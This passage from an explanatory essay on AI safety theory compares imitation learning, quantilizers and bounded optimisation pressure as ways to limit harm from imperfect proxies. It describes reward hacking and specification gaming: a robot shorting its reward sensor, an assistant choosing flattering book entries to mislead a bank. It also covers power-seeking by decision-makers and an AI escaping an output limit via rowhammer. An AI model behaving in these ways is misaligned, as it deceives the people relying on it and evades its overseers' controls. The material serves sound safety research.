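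For longer tasks, the designer could permit an action only if the human has already taken it in the same state. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, say that this may suffice for a weak agent in a simple environment. In a complex environment the agent hardly ever sees exactly the same state twice, and if the environment changes, an action that was safe last time may no longer be safe.

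"Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism" (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a reward-seeking agent that considers many models of the world and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result among the plausible ones. When a mentor seems likely to do much better, the agent lets the mentor choose. Cohen and Hutter prove that a designer can make such an agent very unlikely to cause a given type of event for the first time, even without knowing how to describe the event. The agent therefore comes close to being a strong optimiser that causes only kinds of events that have happened before. They acknowledge that the calculations it requires are intractable in general.

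Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, applied the same caution to pure imitation. Their imitator starts with a set of possible models of the human, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights whenever it sees the human choose. It takes a model seriously if the model's weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all the likelier ones. If Π_α is the set of models that pass this test and h is the history so far, the imitator takes action a with probability

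$$\pi^i(a \mid h) = \min_{\pi' \in \Pi_\alpha} \pi'(a \mid h).$$

These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remainder,

$$\theta(h) = 1 - \sum_a \pi^i(a \mid h),$$

it asks the human to choose.

Suppose the bicycle shop's imitator has two plausible models of the manager. In the first, the manager would email customers with probability 0.60, raise a price with probability 0.40 and never buy fake reviews. In the second, the probabilities are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. The imitator then sends the emails with probability 0.50, raises the price with probability 0.40 and asks the manager with probability 0.10. It never buys reviews on its own initiative, because one plausible model gives that action probability zero.

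If the true model of the human is in the plausible set, the imitator is never more likely to take an action without asking than the human would be to take it. If the imitator asks the human with probability θ, the actions the human then chooses add at most θ times the human's probability, so the total is at most 1 + θ times the human's. These factors multiply over many steps. If the imitator asked 10% of the time for 100 steps, a trajectory could be up to 1.1¹⁰⁰ (nearly 14,000) times as likely as under the human. The guarantee therefore depends on the imitator asking less and less often.

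Cohen and colleagues proved that it does, with the bound

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \theta_t^3\right] \le |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right),$$

where |A| is the number of possible actions and w is the prior weight of the true model. Because the sum of the cubes is finite, the probability of asking must become small, although the questions need never stop altogether. For instance, if the imitator asked with probability 1/√t at step t, the cubes would have a finite sum, but it would still ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps.

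They also proved that events that are extremely unlikely when the human acts remain unlikely when the imitator acts, provided that the world responds to an action the same way whoever chose it. Earlier guarantees in imitation learning relied on an environment that restarts, such as one where a driving agent gets a new car after every crash. This guarantee covers a single run with no restarts, which is the relevant case for a catastrophe.

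The researchers tested the imitator on an invented travel agency. An employee picks four yes-or-no features of a restaurant for each of three clients, using a fixed set of probabilities for each client. There are about half a million possible models of the employee. A client leaves if the recommendations favour the wrong set of probabilities over the right one by more than 100 to 1. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked roughly 487 questions per run and no client left. Clients wanted a recommendation in only three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked a question in about 4% of those steps.

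The proven bounds are far weaker than this performance. With the toy example's 17 actions, its α of 10⁻¹⁴ and equal prior weights on all the models, the bound on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although the sum could never exceed 32,768 in a run of that length. With the same numbers, the bound on the probability of a bad event falls below 100% only for events so unlikely under the human that the odds against them would take more than ten billion billion digits to write out. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α unfortunate and do not know whether it can be improved. For now, the theorems show that the boundary can be enforced in principle, but they do not give a probability that anyone could use in a safety case.

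The design also has practical drawbacks. A human must be on call for as long as the system runs, because the training never ends. An imitator that reprices stock overnight might have to wake the manager or wait until morning. The set of models must also include the true model of the human from the start. One way to make this plausible is to include every program that runs in linear time, but the imitator is then computable in theory and infeasible to run in practice. A smaller set makes the calculation feasible, but it becomes doubtful that the set contains the true model. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that some mismatch between any computational model and the real person is inevitable, and they leave approximate matches to future research.

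Engineers can approximate the idea by training several imitators and asking the human whenever the imitators disagree. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Menda and others that combined this test with a check on how far the imitator's action was from the demonstrator's, and found the combination more robust. But networks trained on the same records may make the same mistake, in which case they would not disagree and the human would not be asked.

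### Machines do tasks in inhuman ways

Even if the boundary held perfectly, imitation could be an inefficient way to get work done. Paul Christiano makes this objection in *Against mimicry*, published on Arbital, a website that carries his essays on AI control. He accepts that an AI that "never does anything you wouldn't do" would avoid most catastrophes, for simple reasons. But he expects that most realistic systems, even if they are superhuman in many respects, will be unable to match a person exactly in any rich domain, and it is then unclear what they should do instead.

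His example is a robot learning to stack blocks. The human stacks them in about three seconds in 95% of trials, and the pile collapses in the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can knock them over just as the human does. If the robot always fails, its KL divergence from the human is log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, because the human fails in one trial out of twenty. If it ever stacks the blocks slowly, it does something the human never does and the divergence becomes infinite, so a robot that minimises KL divergence will fail every time.

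The designer wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly, which is outside the human repertoire on all three readings. A strict boundary excludes this harmless success because no human does it, which is the same reason it excludes a catastrophe.

Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, also by Christiano, describes a similar problem in a video game. The human player sometimes collects a star, which the AI cannot learn to do. A classifier trained to tell the two players apart may label anyone who collects a star as human. If the designer then trains the AI to be classified as human, the AI spends its time trying to collect stars and scores few points, although it could have matched the human's score by playing differently.

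Christiano's remedy is for the human to act more like the machine. The player learns what gives them away as human, stops collecting stars, and tries to score well while looking like an AI. The designer then trains a new classifier, and the process repeats. Where the machine's movements are too strange for a person to reproduce, the player can direct an AI assistant with commands such as "move to point X". The demonstrations then show things that both the human and the machine can do.

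This makes imitation more practical, but it changes the repertoire that was supposed to make it safe. Although the human still directs each demonstration, the designer can no longer appeal to centuries of human behaviour, which are weak evidence of what people do while impersonating a machine through an AI assistant.

Christiano did not expect imitating people to become radically harder as AI systems improve. Language models have weakened the objection for text, since they learn to write well by predicting human writing. The gap between human and machine methods remains for a robot whose joints differ from a person's, or a trading program that acts in microseconds.

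Christiano thinks the sensible response when exact imitation is impossible is to fall back on maximisation, for example by training the system to maximise a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. The rater can then give the slow robot full marks. But the system is now searching for whatever the rater scores highly, so its safety depends on the rater's judgement and on how hard it searches.

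## Bounded optimisation pressure as the explanation

A rater's score, like the bicycle shop's revenue, is a proxy for what the designer wants. Such proxies are fairly accurate over ordinary outputs but fail at the extremes, and a system reaches the extremes only if something selects strongly for a high score. The pressure explanation is that an imitator is safe because it adds no such selection beyond what the human it imitates has already done.

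### How proxies fail as selection gets stronger

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, divide it into four kinds of failure, which they expect to appear, roughly speaking, at successively higher levels of optimisation:

- Regressional failure comes from noise. The plans with the highest predicted revenue include many whose revenue the forecast happened to overstate, so the chosen plan earns less than predicted, though it may still be a good plan.
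- Causal failure comes from mistaking a sign of success for a cause of it. The rack outside a bicycle shop is full on busy days, but an assistant that fills the rack itself will not bring in customers.
- Extremal failure occurs when the search leaves the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated.
- In adversarial failure, another agent manipulates the proxy. The opponent need not come from outside, because a search through a rich enough set of plans or programs can turn one up.

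Extremal failure is especially worrying because a designer may see the proxy work well under weak selection and learn nothing about what will happen under strong selection. If the ordering is right, an imitator should mostly meet the failures that people already meet at their own level of search. But Demski and Garrabrant offer the ordering as a rough generalisation in an informal survey, and nobody has measured the levels at which the failures appear.

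El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that whether strong selection spoils a proxy depends on the tail of the error distribution, or how common very large errors are. Suppose a forecast of a plan's revenue is usually wrong by a few hundred, but one plan in 10,000 has its revenue overstated by a million. An assistant that picks the plan with the highest forecast from 100 random plans has about a 1% chance of encountering such an error. An assistant that picks from a million plans is almost certain to choose a plan with one. If no error exceeded a few hundred, the second assistant would find a better plan than the first.

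*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that any misspecification, however small, allows a catastrophic proxy. But the proxy constructed in the proof is not natural, and according to the paper, the most natural proxies are likely to be well aligned if the designer has ruled out all but small errors.

Weak selection can also make a poor proxy useful. Marklund and colleagues proved that a capable enough optimiser of an imperfect objective causes catastrophe. They also studied an agent that stays close to a random choice among the policies that would be best without any information about the objective. They proved that, however little the designer communicates about the true goal, at least one proxy lets a sufficiently constrained agent do better than those policies, but they did not prove this for every proxy.

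*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) includes a calculation that shows both the pattern the pressure explanation predicts and an exception. The base distribution has an average true reward of about 0.31. As optimisation for one proxy that overrates rare, poor outputs increases, the true reward rises to about 0.67 and then falls to about 0.40. A more limited method, which can only shift the base probabilities by a fixed amount along one feature, ends at 0.60 and avoids most of the fall.

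The second proxy overrates an output that is easy to reach from the base distribution. The true reward falls from the start, and the limited method brings it down to 0.04 while the proxy score is 0.87. Limited pressure does not prevent this because it protects against errors that only strong selection can reach.

### The human's search and the selection added to it

Bounded optimisation pressure limits a system only relative to the person it imitates. An imitator of a chess grandmaster plays very strong chess because years of study and search went into the moves it reproduces. If a trader has spent ten years perfecting a fraud, a faithful imitator commits the fraud just as often, without any added optimisation pressure.

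There is still a reason to trust a person's own search more than selection added afterwards. A shop manager who wants revenue also wants to keep her friends and stay out of prison, so she drops many profitable plans before anyone hears of them. Real consequences, such as angry customers and unpaid bills, have also tested her habits. A program that then ranks her remaining ideas by predicted revenue applies none of these checks and favours any bad idea she failed to drop. This reason is weaker if the person was already chasing a narrow proxy, as a salesperson paid entirely on commission may be.

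### Density ratio, bits and KL divergence

To measure added selection, let H(a) be the probability of output a under the base distribution, and P(a) its probability under the steered system. The density ratio is

$$\rho(a) = \frac{P(a)}{H(a)},$$

and the bits of selection on that output are log₂ ρ(a). An exact imitator has a ratio of 1 and zero bits for every output. In the bicycle shop example, choosing the most lucrative of 1,000 imitated plans raised the chance of fake reviews from 0.2% to about 86%. That is a density ratio of about 430, or 8.8 bits.

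KL divergence is the average number of bits over the outputs that the steered system produces:

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,H) = \sum_a P(a)\,\log_2\frac{P(a)}{H(a)}.$$

A designer who monitors only the KL divergence can miss a large increase in the probability of a disastrous action, because the KL divergence averages the log density ratio over everything the system does. Suppose a steered system behaves like the human in 99% of cases, and in the other 1% takes a disastrous action that the human would take once in a million. The density ratio for that action is 10,000, or 13.3 bits, but the KL divergence is only about 0.12 bits.

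*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the χ² divergence, which is more sensitive to such cases. It is the average density ratio under the steered system, minus 1, and is about 100 in the same example. The paper proves a lower bound on how much true reward a policy gains over the base policy. The bound is a term for the policy's proxy reward minus a penalty that grows with the χ² divergence. If the designer optimises this bound instead of the raw proxy, the system cannot end up with a high proxy reward and less true reward than it started with. But the bound can be too cautious. In some environments, a policy exists that improves both the proxy and the true reward, but no policy raises the bound above zero.

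### Taylor's quantilizer

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer limits the density ratio directly, for every output at once. Taylor was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* summarises her proposal. The designer chooses a base distribution, such as a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to take them, and a fraction q. The quantilizer then works in three steps:

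1. It ranks the actions by proxy score.
2. It keeps the best-scoring actions that together make up a fraction q of the base probability.
3. It samples one of these, in proportion to its base probability.

The quantilizer imitates the base distribution when q = 1 and becomes an optimiser over everything that distribution can produce as q approaches zero.

The kept actions had a total probability of q, and they now have a total probability of 1, so each becomes 1/q times as likely as before. (If an action straddles the cut-off, the quantilizer keeps only part of its probability.) Every other action has probability zero. For every action, therefore,

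$$Q_q(a) \le \frac{H(a)}{q}.$$

Let c(a) be the harm that action a does, with c(a) never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[c] = \sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a H(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_H[c].$$

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm under the base distribution. If the human would cause a catastrophe once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one at most once in 10,000. With q = 0.000001, the bound on the probability of catastrophe is 1, so there is no guarantee.

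The designer doesn't need a list of catastrophic actions or a proxy that scores them correctly. The bound holds even if all the harmful actions have the highest proxy scores. Ten mismeasured plans in a million were enough to make the penalised optimiser fail every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that gave the million plans equal base probability would keep 10,000 of them and, if all ten mismeasured plans were among those, would pick one of the ten in 0.1% of runs.

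Taylor also proved that no other strategy does better under the same limit. If no action may become more than 1/q times as likely as before, the highest expected score comes from raising the probability of the best-scoring action to its limit, then that of the next best, and so on until no probability is left, which is what quantilising does.

An example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how quantilising can beat both alternatives. A text generator has three possible outputs:

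| Output | Base probability | True acceptability | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Hack | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Sampling from the base distribution gives an average acceptability of 0.74. An optimiser applies 5.6 bits of selection and always picks the hack, which has an acceptability of 0.4. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 keeps the hack and nearly all of the good output's probability, so it picks the hack 4% of the time and averages 0.88. With q = 0.02, the quantilizer always picks the hack, as the optimiser does.

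The limit applies to good actions too. If a human would think of a cure once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 finds it at most once in ten million. Quantilising is useful only when good enough actions are much more common in the base distribution than disasters. The designer can then set q near the frequency of good actions and well above that of disasters. Fake reviews in the shop example are too common for this, because at a base rate of 0.2%, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 buys them in up to 20% of runs.

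### When quantilising beats imitation and optimisation

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, asked which strategy has the best guarantee under different assumptions about what the proxy leaves out. He writes the true performance of an action as

$$U^*(a) = U(a) + I(a),$$

where U is the proxy and I is the hidden part. He assumes that the human demonstrations are adequate, in the sense that the hidden part averages at least −k over them. A teacher may forget to mention some requirement, but will on average respect it.

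The best strategy then depends on how good or bad the hidden part can be.

| Limits on the hidden part | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| Never above zero, may be arbitrarily bad | Quantilising | Quantilizer's average proxy score − k/q |
| Never below −c, may be arbitrarily good | Optimising or imitating | Best proxy score − c, or the human's average proxy score − k |
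| No limit either way | Imitating | Human's average proxy score − k |

The first row matches Taylor's setting, in which the proxy can overstate an action's value but never understate it. Suppose the shop's managers cause hidden losses of 500 a year on average. With q = 0.1, a quantilizer's hidden losses could reach 5,000 a year. Its guarantee is better than an imitator's only if the best-scoring tenth of plans brings in at least 4,500 more than the average plan.

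A quantilizer loses its guarantee in the last row because hidden benefits can offset hidden harm in the demonstrations. Suppose one researcher in a hundred does hidden good worth a billion, another does hidden damage of a billion, and the rest do neither. The average hidden effect is zero, so the demonstrations are adequate. If the proxy ranks the second researcher highly and the first poorly, a quantilizer keeps the damage and discards the good that offset it, whereas an imitator keeps both.

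Carey also considers systems that pick the single action with the best weighted sum of proxy score and similarity to human behaviour. Even though they give weight to similarity, these systems may choose an action that the human would almost never take. Such an action has an enormous density ratio, so the possible loss has no limit.

He tested quantilising on three simulated tasks, in each of which an agent trained on the proxy alone does something the designer does not want:

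- In Mountain Car, the agent should drive to a finish line quickly, but the proxy rewards being far to the right. The optimiser stayed on the right-hand hill.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot should move forward without falling, but the proxy rewards leaning forward. The optimiser leaned forward and fell over.
- In Video Pinball, the proxy is the score in the game, and the designer objects to trapping the ball between two bumpers. The optimiser trapped it there indefinitely.

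People supplied 901, 3,835 and 380 demonstrations respectively. Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy score and trained each quantilizer to imitate only the top fraction q, with q as low as 0.01. He compared these with an imitator of all the demonstrations and with the optimiser, using five random seeds for the quantilizers.

The quantilizers achieved higher true performance than the optimiser in all three tasks, but they did not consistently beat plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better than the imitator, but those with larger q were not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

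Video Pinball was the only one of the three tasks in which the theory gives quantilising a guarantee. Carey points out that a real quantiliser has only a sample from the base distribution and learns only an approximation of the best fraction. The small sample may be part of the trouble, since the best 1% of 380 games is about four. The experiments support limiting optimisation when the proxy is bad, but they give little reason to add even mild selection to an imitator that already does the task.

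### Quantilising with corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) applied the same idea without human demonstrations. In the paper's setting, an agent sees a reward in each state, but in some states the reward is false. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading.

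Their simplest quantilising agent explores until it has visited every state. It then picks a state at random from all those whose observed reward is at least a threshold δ, goes there and stays. If m of the n states are corrupt, and δ is set to 1 − √(m/n), the average reward it loses per step, compared with an agent that knew the true rewards, is at most

$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{m/n}\right)^2.$$

Rewards run from 0 to 1. If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the loss is at most about 0.06. Ordinary reward-maximising agents can lose nearly everything under the same conditions. The proof assumes that the agent can stay in any state and that high true rewards are common. For example, at least half of the states that might be corrupt must have a true reward of at least 0.5.

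The researchers then ran agents on a board of 25 squares. One corrupt square showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and there were one, two or four goal squares worth 0.9 each. They compared quantilising with Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action, and with softmax, a variant that chooses actions at random but favours those with higher values. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

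| Goal squares | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | Quantilising, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.594 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.738 | 0.765 |

Quantilising did much better than the other methods when there were several goal squares. Its results varied greatly, though, because some runs settled on the corrupt square. With one goal square and δ at 0.8, it did little better than softmax. An even choice between the goal square and the corrupt one would have averaged about 0.45, so the agent must have ended up on the corrupt square far more often than the simple theory predicts.

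Softmax failed although it also acts at random. If many actions lead to the same corrupt state, choosing among them randomly still leads there most of the time. Everitt and his colleagues warn that choosing randomly among high-scoring policies has the same weakness, because the policies may all get their reward from one corrupt state. Their more general agent samples among policies that get their rewards from different states, but they define it for theoretical purposes only, because it needs far too much data and computation to run.

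They also discuss a boat-racing game in which an agent circled in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets, instead of finishing the race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning. They suggest that a quantilizer would probably need to give up only about 20% of the score to choose from a wide range of winning policies.

### How far to trust the base distribution

A quantilizer's guarantee depends on the quality of its base distribution. Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its average error. Testing alone can't provide that estimate for rare catastrophes, because a designer would need about three million trials without an incident to be 95% confident that a risk is below one in a million.

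If the designer uses a learned model of the human, the bound depends on the harm expected from the model's outputs, not the human's. Suppose the human would never produce a certain disastrous output, but the model gives it a probability of one in 10,000 because it must assign some probability to acts missing from its training data. With q = 0.01, the bound allows that output in up to 1% of decisions.

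A very accurate model causes a different problem, which is that it leaves the quantilizer little to select from. If the model predicts that this manager will almost certainly email lapsed customers this morning, the best 1% of its predictions will mostly be emails to lapsed customers. The designer then has to widen the distribution, perhaps by having the model predict what a thousand different managers would do, and the base risk comes to include whatever the worst of them would do.

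A defender of quantilising can reply that society already tolerates the base risk whenever it lets people do the job. A designer who trusts human managers with a decision can accept some small multiple of their risk in return for better results. This is reasonable for q = 0.5 or 0.1. But lowering q usually makes the system look better in tests, and Demski and Garrabrant warn that a designer can keep lowering it, with performance seeming to improve, until the system fails, possibly with no earlier sign of trouble.

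### Repeated decisions and delegation

The bound covers one choice. If a quantilizer makes many separate decisions, each with its own small risk, the expected harms add up, as they do for a human. The trouble is greater when a catastrophe needs a whole sequence of steps and the quantilizer selects again at each one. The density ratio of the trajectory can then be as high as

$$\left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^T$$

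after T steps. Keeping the better half of the options looks very cautious, but after 20 steps the ratio can exceed a million, and a base risk of one in a million no longer gives any guarantee. This is a worst case, reached only if every step of the harmful trajectory ranks in the better half. A proxy that rewards progress towards a harmful outcome would rank the steps in just that way. MIRI lists poor behaviour in repeated games among the known weaknesses of quantilizers.

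The designer can avoid the multiplication by quantilising once, over whole trajectories or whole policies. The ratio for the complete trajectory is then at most 1/q, however long the trajectory is, but selection is much weaker. For a month of running the shop, q = 0.01 gives something like the best month in a hundred, whereas selecting at every decision could give a month that no manager has ever had. Complete months are also harder to sample and score than single decisions.

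Delegation raises a similar concern, because an agent that seeks only a good enough result might get it by building an optimiser, which would apply all the pressure the designer had tried to avoid. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will avoid this if handing a decision to an optimiser is very unlikely under the base distribution. The density ratio limits that action like any other. This works for exotic delegation, such as writing a new superhuman planner, but less well for ordinary delegation, since many managers already let pricing software maximise revenue. Demski and Garrabrant add that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilising when it improves itself or builds other agents.

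### Limiting computing power instead

The density ratio also shows the flaw in Houshalter's abandoned idea of limiting how much computation a system can use. The ratio compares how often the system produces an output with how often a human would, regardless of how much computation went into finding that output.

Suppose the shop's assistant has time to score only ten plans. If it draws them at random from what managers would propose, no plan can become more than ten times as likely as before, so the time limit also limits how strongly the assistant can favour any plan. But a more capable assistant may have learned in training which kinds of plan score well. Its ten candidates might then include one of the mismeasured plans every time, and it could choose that plan in a fraction of a second. The search for high-scoring plans took place during training, so a limit on computing power at run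 time does not restrict it.

Limited computing power can also make an imitator's predictions less accurate, so that it misses considerations that would have stopped a careful manager from taking a bad step.

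## When the two explanations agree and when they predict different things

If a designer knows whether an imitator is safe because of its restricted repertoire or because of bounded optimisation pressure, they can relax the other limit. Under some definitions of the repertoire, they cannot relax one limit alone, because restricting either one also restricts the other.

### One limit described twice

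Suppose the repertoire contains every trajectory that the human would follow with probability at least ε, and a perfect optimiser picks the trajectory τ* with the highest score in it. The optimiser follows τ* every time, so its density ratio is

$$\rho(\tau^*) = \frac{1}{H(\tau^*)} \le \frac{1}{\varepsilon},$$

and every other trajectory has a ratio of zero. No trajectory becomes more than 1/ε times as likely as before, and the proof of the quantilizer's bound needs nothing else. The optimiser's expected harm is therefore at most 1/ε times the human's, however hard it searches. If ε is 1%, the rule "only do what managers do at least once in a hundred times" is also a cap of 100 on the density ratio, or about 6.6 bits of selection.

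Conversely, a bound on optimisation pressure also restricts the repertoire, even if nobody lists the permitted actions. If a system's density ratio never exceeds 1/q, then anything it does with probability at least p has a human probability of at least pq. With q = 0.01, anything the system does once in a hundred runs, the human would do at least once in ten thousand.

The two designs share a bound but can behave differently within it. Suppose the human causes a catastrophe once in a thousand runs, and both ε and q are 1%. The restricted optimiser never causes a catastrophe, because no catastrophic trajectory reaches the threshold ε, whereas the quantilizer may cause one in up to 10% of runs. But the quantilizer, unlike the restricted optimiser, can sometimes produce a good plan that fewer than one manager in a hundred would think of.

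This equivalence holds only if the threshold applies to single trajectories. Long trajectories are all so improbable that a designer has to group them into kinds, and a threshold on kinds doesn't limit the density ratio of each trajectory. Suppose 30% of managers would email lapsed customers, but only one in a million would send an email promising refunds that the shop will never pay. An optimiser that may send any email to lapsed customers will send that one every time if it scores highest. Emailing lapsed customers then has a density ratio of only 3.3, but sending that particular email has a ratio of a million. The designer can restore the limit by letting the optimiser choose the kind and having the imitator write the email.

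### Selection measured in bits of output

One critic of quantilizers reached a similar equivalence by another route. The critic claims that a quantilizer that keeps the best fraction q performs about as well as a perfect optimiser that can output only log₂(1/q) bits, and concludes from this that quantilizers are a failure. With q = 1/1,024, the optimiser can output ten bits, enough to name one item on a list of 1,024.

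To show that the optimiser does at least as well, the critic samples a long list of strategies in advance from the base distribution. About one in 1,024 of them is among the best-scoring 1/1,024 of that distribution. The chance that the first 8,192 entries include none of these is about 0.03%. Since 13 bits are enough to specify any one of those entries, an optimiser with 13 bits of output can almost always pick a strategy from the best-scoring 1/1,024.

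The critic assumes that a random strategy matches any given n-bit description with probability about 2⁻ⁿ, and uses this to show that the quantilizer does at least as well. The best strategy with a ten-bit description then makes up about 1/1,024 of the distribution. A quantilizer that keeps no more than that fraction will sample only strategies that score at least as well as that strategy.

The critic adds that the people at MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its input and output, and were generally not satisfied with the idea. If a quantilizer is just an AI with a narrow output channel, they should not be satisfied with it either.

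The equivalence is roughly right about scores, but it holds only up to a constant number of bits, and that constant matters for safety. The three extra bits in the example raise the cap on the density ratio from 1,024 to 8,192, and the harm bound rises with it. In the critic's general version, the optimiser also has to output the instructions for generating the list. If an optimiser could set 100 extra bits freely, it would have about 10³⁰ times as many possible outputs.

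A larger problem with the conclusion is that bits of output and bits of selection are different quantities. Suppose an AI can only press a button or leave it alone, and a human would press it one time in a million. An AI that always presses it produces one bit of output but applies about 20 bits of selection. An exact imitator that writes a ten-page letter produces thousands of bits of output and applies no selection.

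The two quantities match only if the output selects from a list sampled from the base distribution. MIRI's example of the danger of maximising is an agent that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. If the agent's ten bits select one of 1,024 trading plans sampled from what human brokers would propose, a crash is at most 1,024 times as likely as with one broker's plan. If the options are instead 1,024 trading programs from some other source, the human crash rate puts no bound on the probability of a crash.

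The critic's conclusion depends largely on the assumption about random strategies, which makes a strategy more probable the shorter its description. Suppose the shortest description of a useful plan takes 60 bits, and that of a disaster that scores even better takes 50. The disaster is then about a thousand times more common in the base distribution, so a quantilizer selective enough to find the plan reliably will also keep the disaster. The critic's pessimism is justified for a quantilizer with this base distribution, but under a human base distribution, a disaster can have a very short description and still be something that people almost never do.

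A reply to the critic gave a case where a human base distribution works. People steer a robot with a joystick and make coffee about half the time. A designer trains an imitator on their attempts and has it sample from the best quarter of its distribution (q = 1/4), where every attempt should succeed. This amounts to two bits of selection, and the reply accepted that it is technically equivalent to giving a superintelligent AI two bits with which to choose the imitator's random seed. If the base distribution were random motor commands instead, almost every sample would leave the robot twitching on the floor, so q would have to be tiny before the robot made any coffee.

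The same reply describes a difference that the equivalence leaves out. A superintelligent AI behind a two-bit channel might affect the world by another route, such as rowhammer, an attack that corrupts computer memory by repeatedly reading neighbouring cells. Neither a restricted repertoire nor a capped density ratio covers this, because both describe the chosen outputs and not the computation behind them.

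### A hundred ordinary steps

The explanations come apart when the designer judges the repertoire one step at a time. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and at each step the human has eight equally likely options whatever came before. There are

$$8^{100} = 2^{300} \approx 2 \times 10^{90}$$

possible trajectories, each with a human probability of 2⁻³⁰⁰. A system that always follows the best-scoring trajectory therefore applies 300 bits of selection, although no single step takes more than three.

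For instance, the bicycle shop's assistant might keep the books and be scored on the profit it reports. A year's accounts contain 100 entries that a competent bookkeeper could each record in any of eight acceptable ways. The assistant picks the most flattering option for all 100, such as valuing the stock at the top of the reasonable range or counting a repair as an improvement to the building. A human bookkeeper who chose at random would pick the most flattering option for about 12 or 13 of them. An auditor who examines any one entry will find nothing wrong with it, but a bank that relies on the accounts may lend to a shop that is nearly insolvent.

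The step-by-step repertoire explanation implies that this assistant is safe, because a human would take each action with probability one in eight. The pressure explanation gives no guarantee of safety, because a density ratio of 2³⁰⁰ would allow the assistant to produce disastrous accounts every time, even if a human would produce them only once in 10⁸⁰ attempts.

The 300 bits are the selection needed to produce one exact trajectory, and most of them may be irrelevant to the harm. Suppose the bank makes the bad loan whenever 20 particular entries all take their most flattering form. A human choosing at random would choose all 20 of those forms with probability 8⁻²⁰, or about once in a billion billion years of accounts. Misleading the bank therefore takes 60 bits of selection, and the other 240 bits determine entries that don't affect the loan.

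A large number of bits does not imply harm either. An assistant that writes a 100-word email by picking the best of eight suitable words at each position also applies 300 bits, and the email will probably be pleasant. With that many bits, a designer can no longer treat the human's record as a guarantee. Whether the accounts or the email do any damage depends on the score and on what the steps can do in combination.

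The step-by-step check is weaker still because a real bookkeeper's choices are not independent. Suppose one bookkeeper in a thousand always picks the most flattering option, and the others pick it one time in eight. After four flattering entries in a row, the odds are about four to one that the bookkeeper is the dishonest one, so the probability that a human would make a fifth is about 83%. As the plan gets worse, its next bad step is therefore more likely to pass the check as something a human would do.

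The pressure calculation also changes, because about one human in a thousand now produces the most flattering accounts from start to finish. The assistant's density ratio is therefore 1,000 (about 10 bits) instead of 2³⁰⁰. A quantilizer that sampled whole years of accounts with q = 0.01 could produce them in up to 10% of runs.

To keep the guarantee, a designer can set a limit for the whole task. A budget of ten bits, spread evenly over 100 steps, allows a tenth of a bit per step, enough to raise an option's probability from 12.5% to about 13.4%. Alternatively, the designer could give the assistant a free choice at three steps, which would use nine bits, and have it imitate the human at the other 97. Both schemes are much stricter than checking that each step looks normal.

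The two explanations also make different assumptions about what is known of the losses the score leaves out. Carey's comparison and *When to use quantilization* both show that plain optimisation has a guarantee only if no action's hidden loss can exceed a known amount. The repertoire explanation is right only if such a limit exists and is tolerable. In the bookkeeping example, single entries have such a limit, but the combination that misleads the bank does not.

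### Weak selection over a wide set

In the opposite case, a system selects weakly from a set of options that no human's behaviour has narrowed. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a result about such systems. A decision-making method is retargetable if changing a parameter, such as the agent's objective, can redirect its choices from one set of outcomes to another. Seeking power roughly means moving to situations from which an agent could reach many different outcomes.

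Their introductory example is a version of the video game Pac-Man with three possible endings. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can finish with a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign values of 10, 5 and 0 to the three endings. In four of them the best ending requires him to stay alive, because he survives in two of the three endings.

This argument does not require maximisation. The same pattern holds for quantilizers and for agents that pick the worst ending, accept anything above a threshold, or draw several endings at random and take the best. For quantilizers, suppose each available option is an outcome or a gamble over outcomes. Let A be the set of options that need no power and B the set of options that do. If B contains n copies of A, then for any objective, at least n times as many rearrangements of its values make a quantilizer favour B over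 A as make it favour A over B.

This result depends on several assumptions:

- The set C is finite, and the quantilizer's base distribution over it is uniform.
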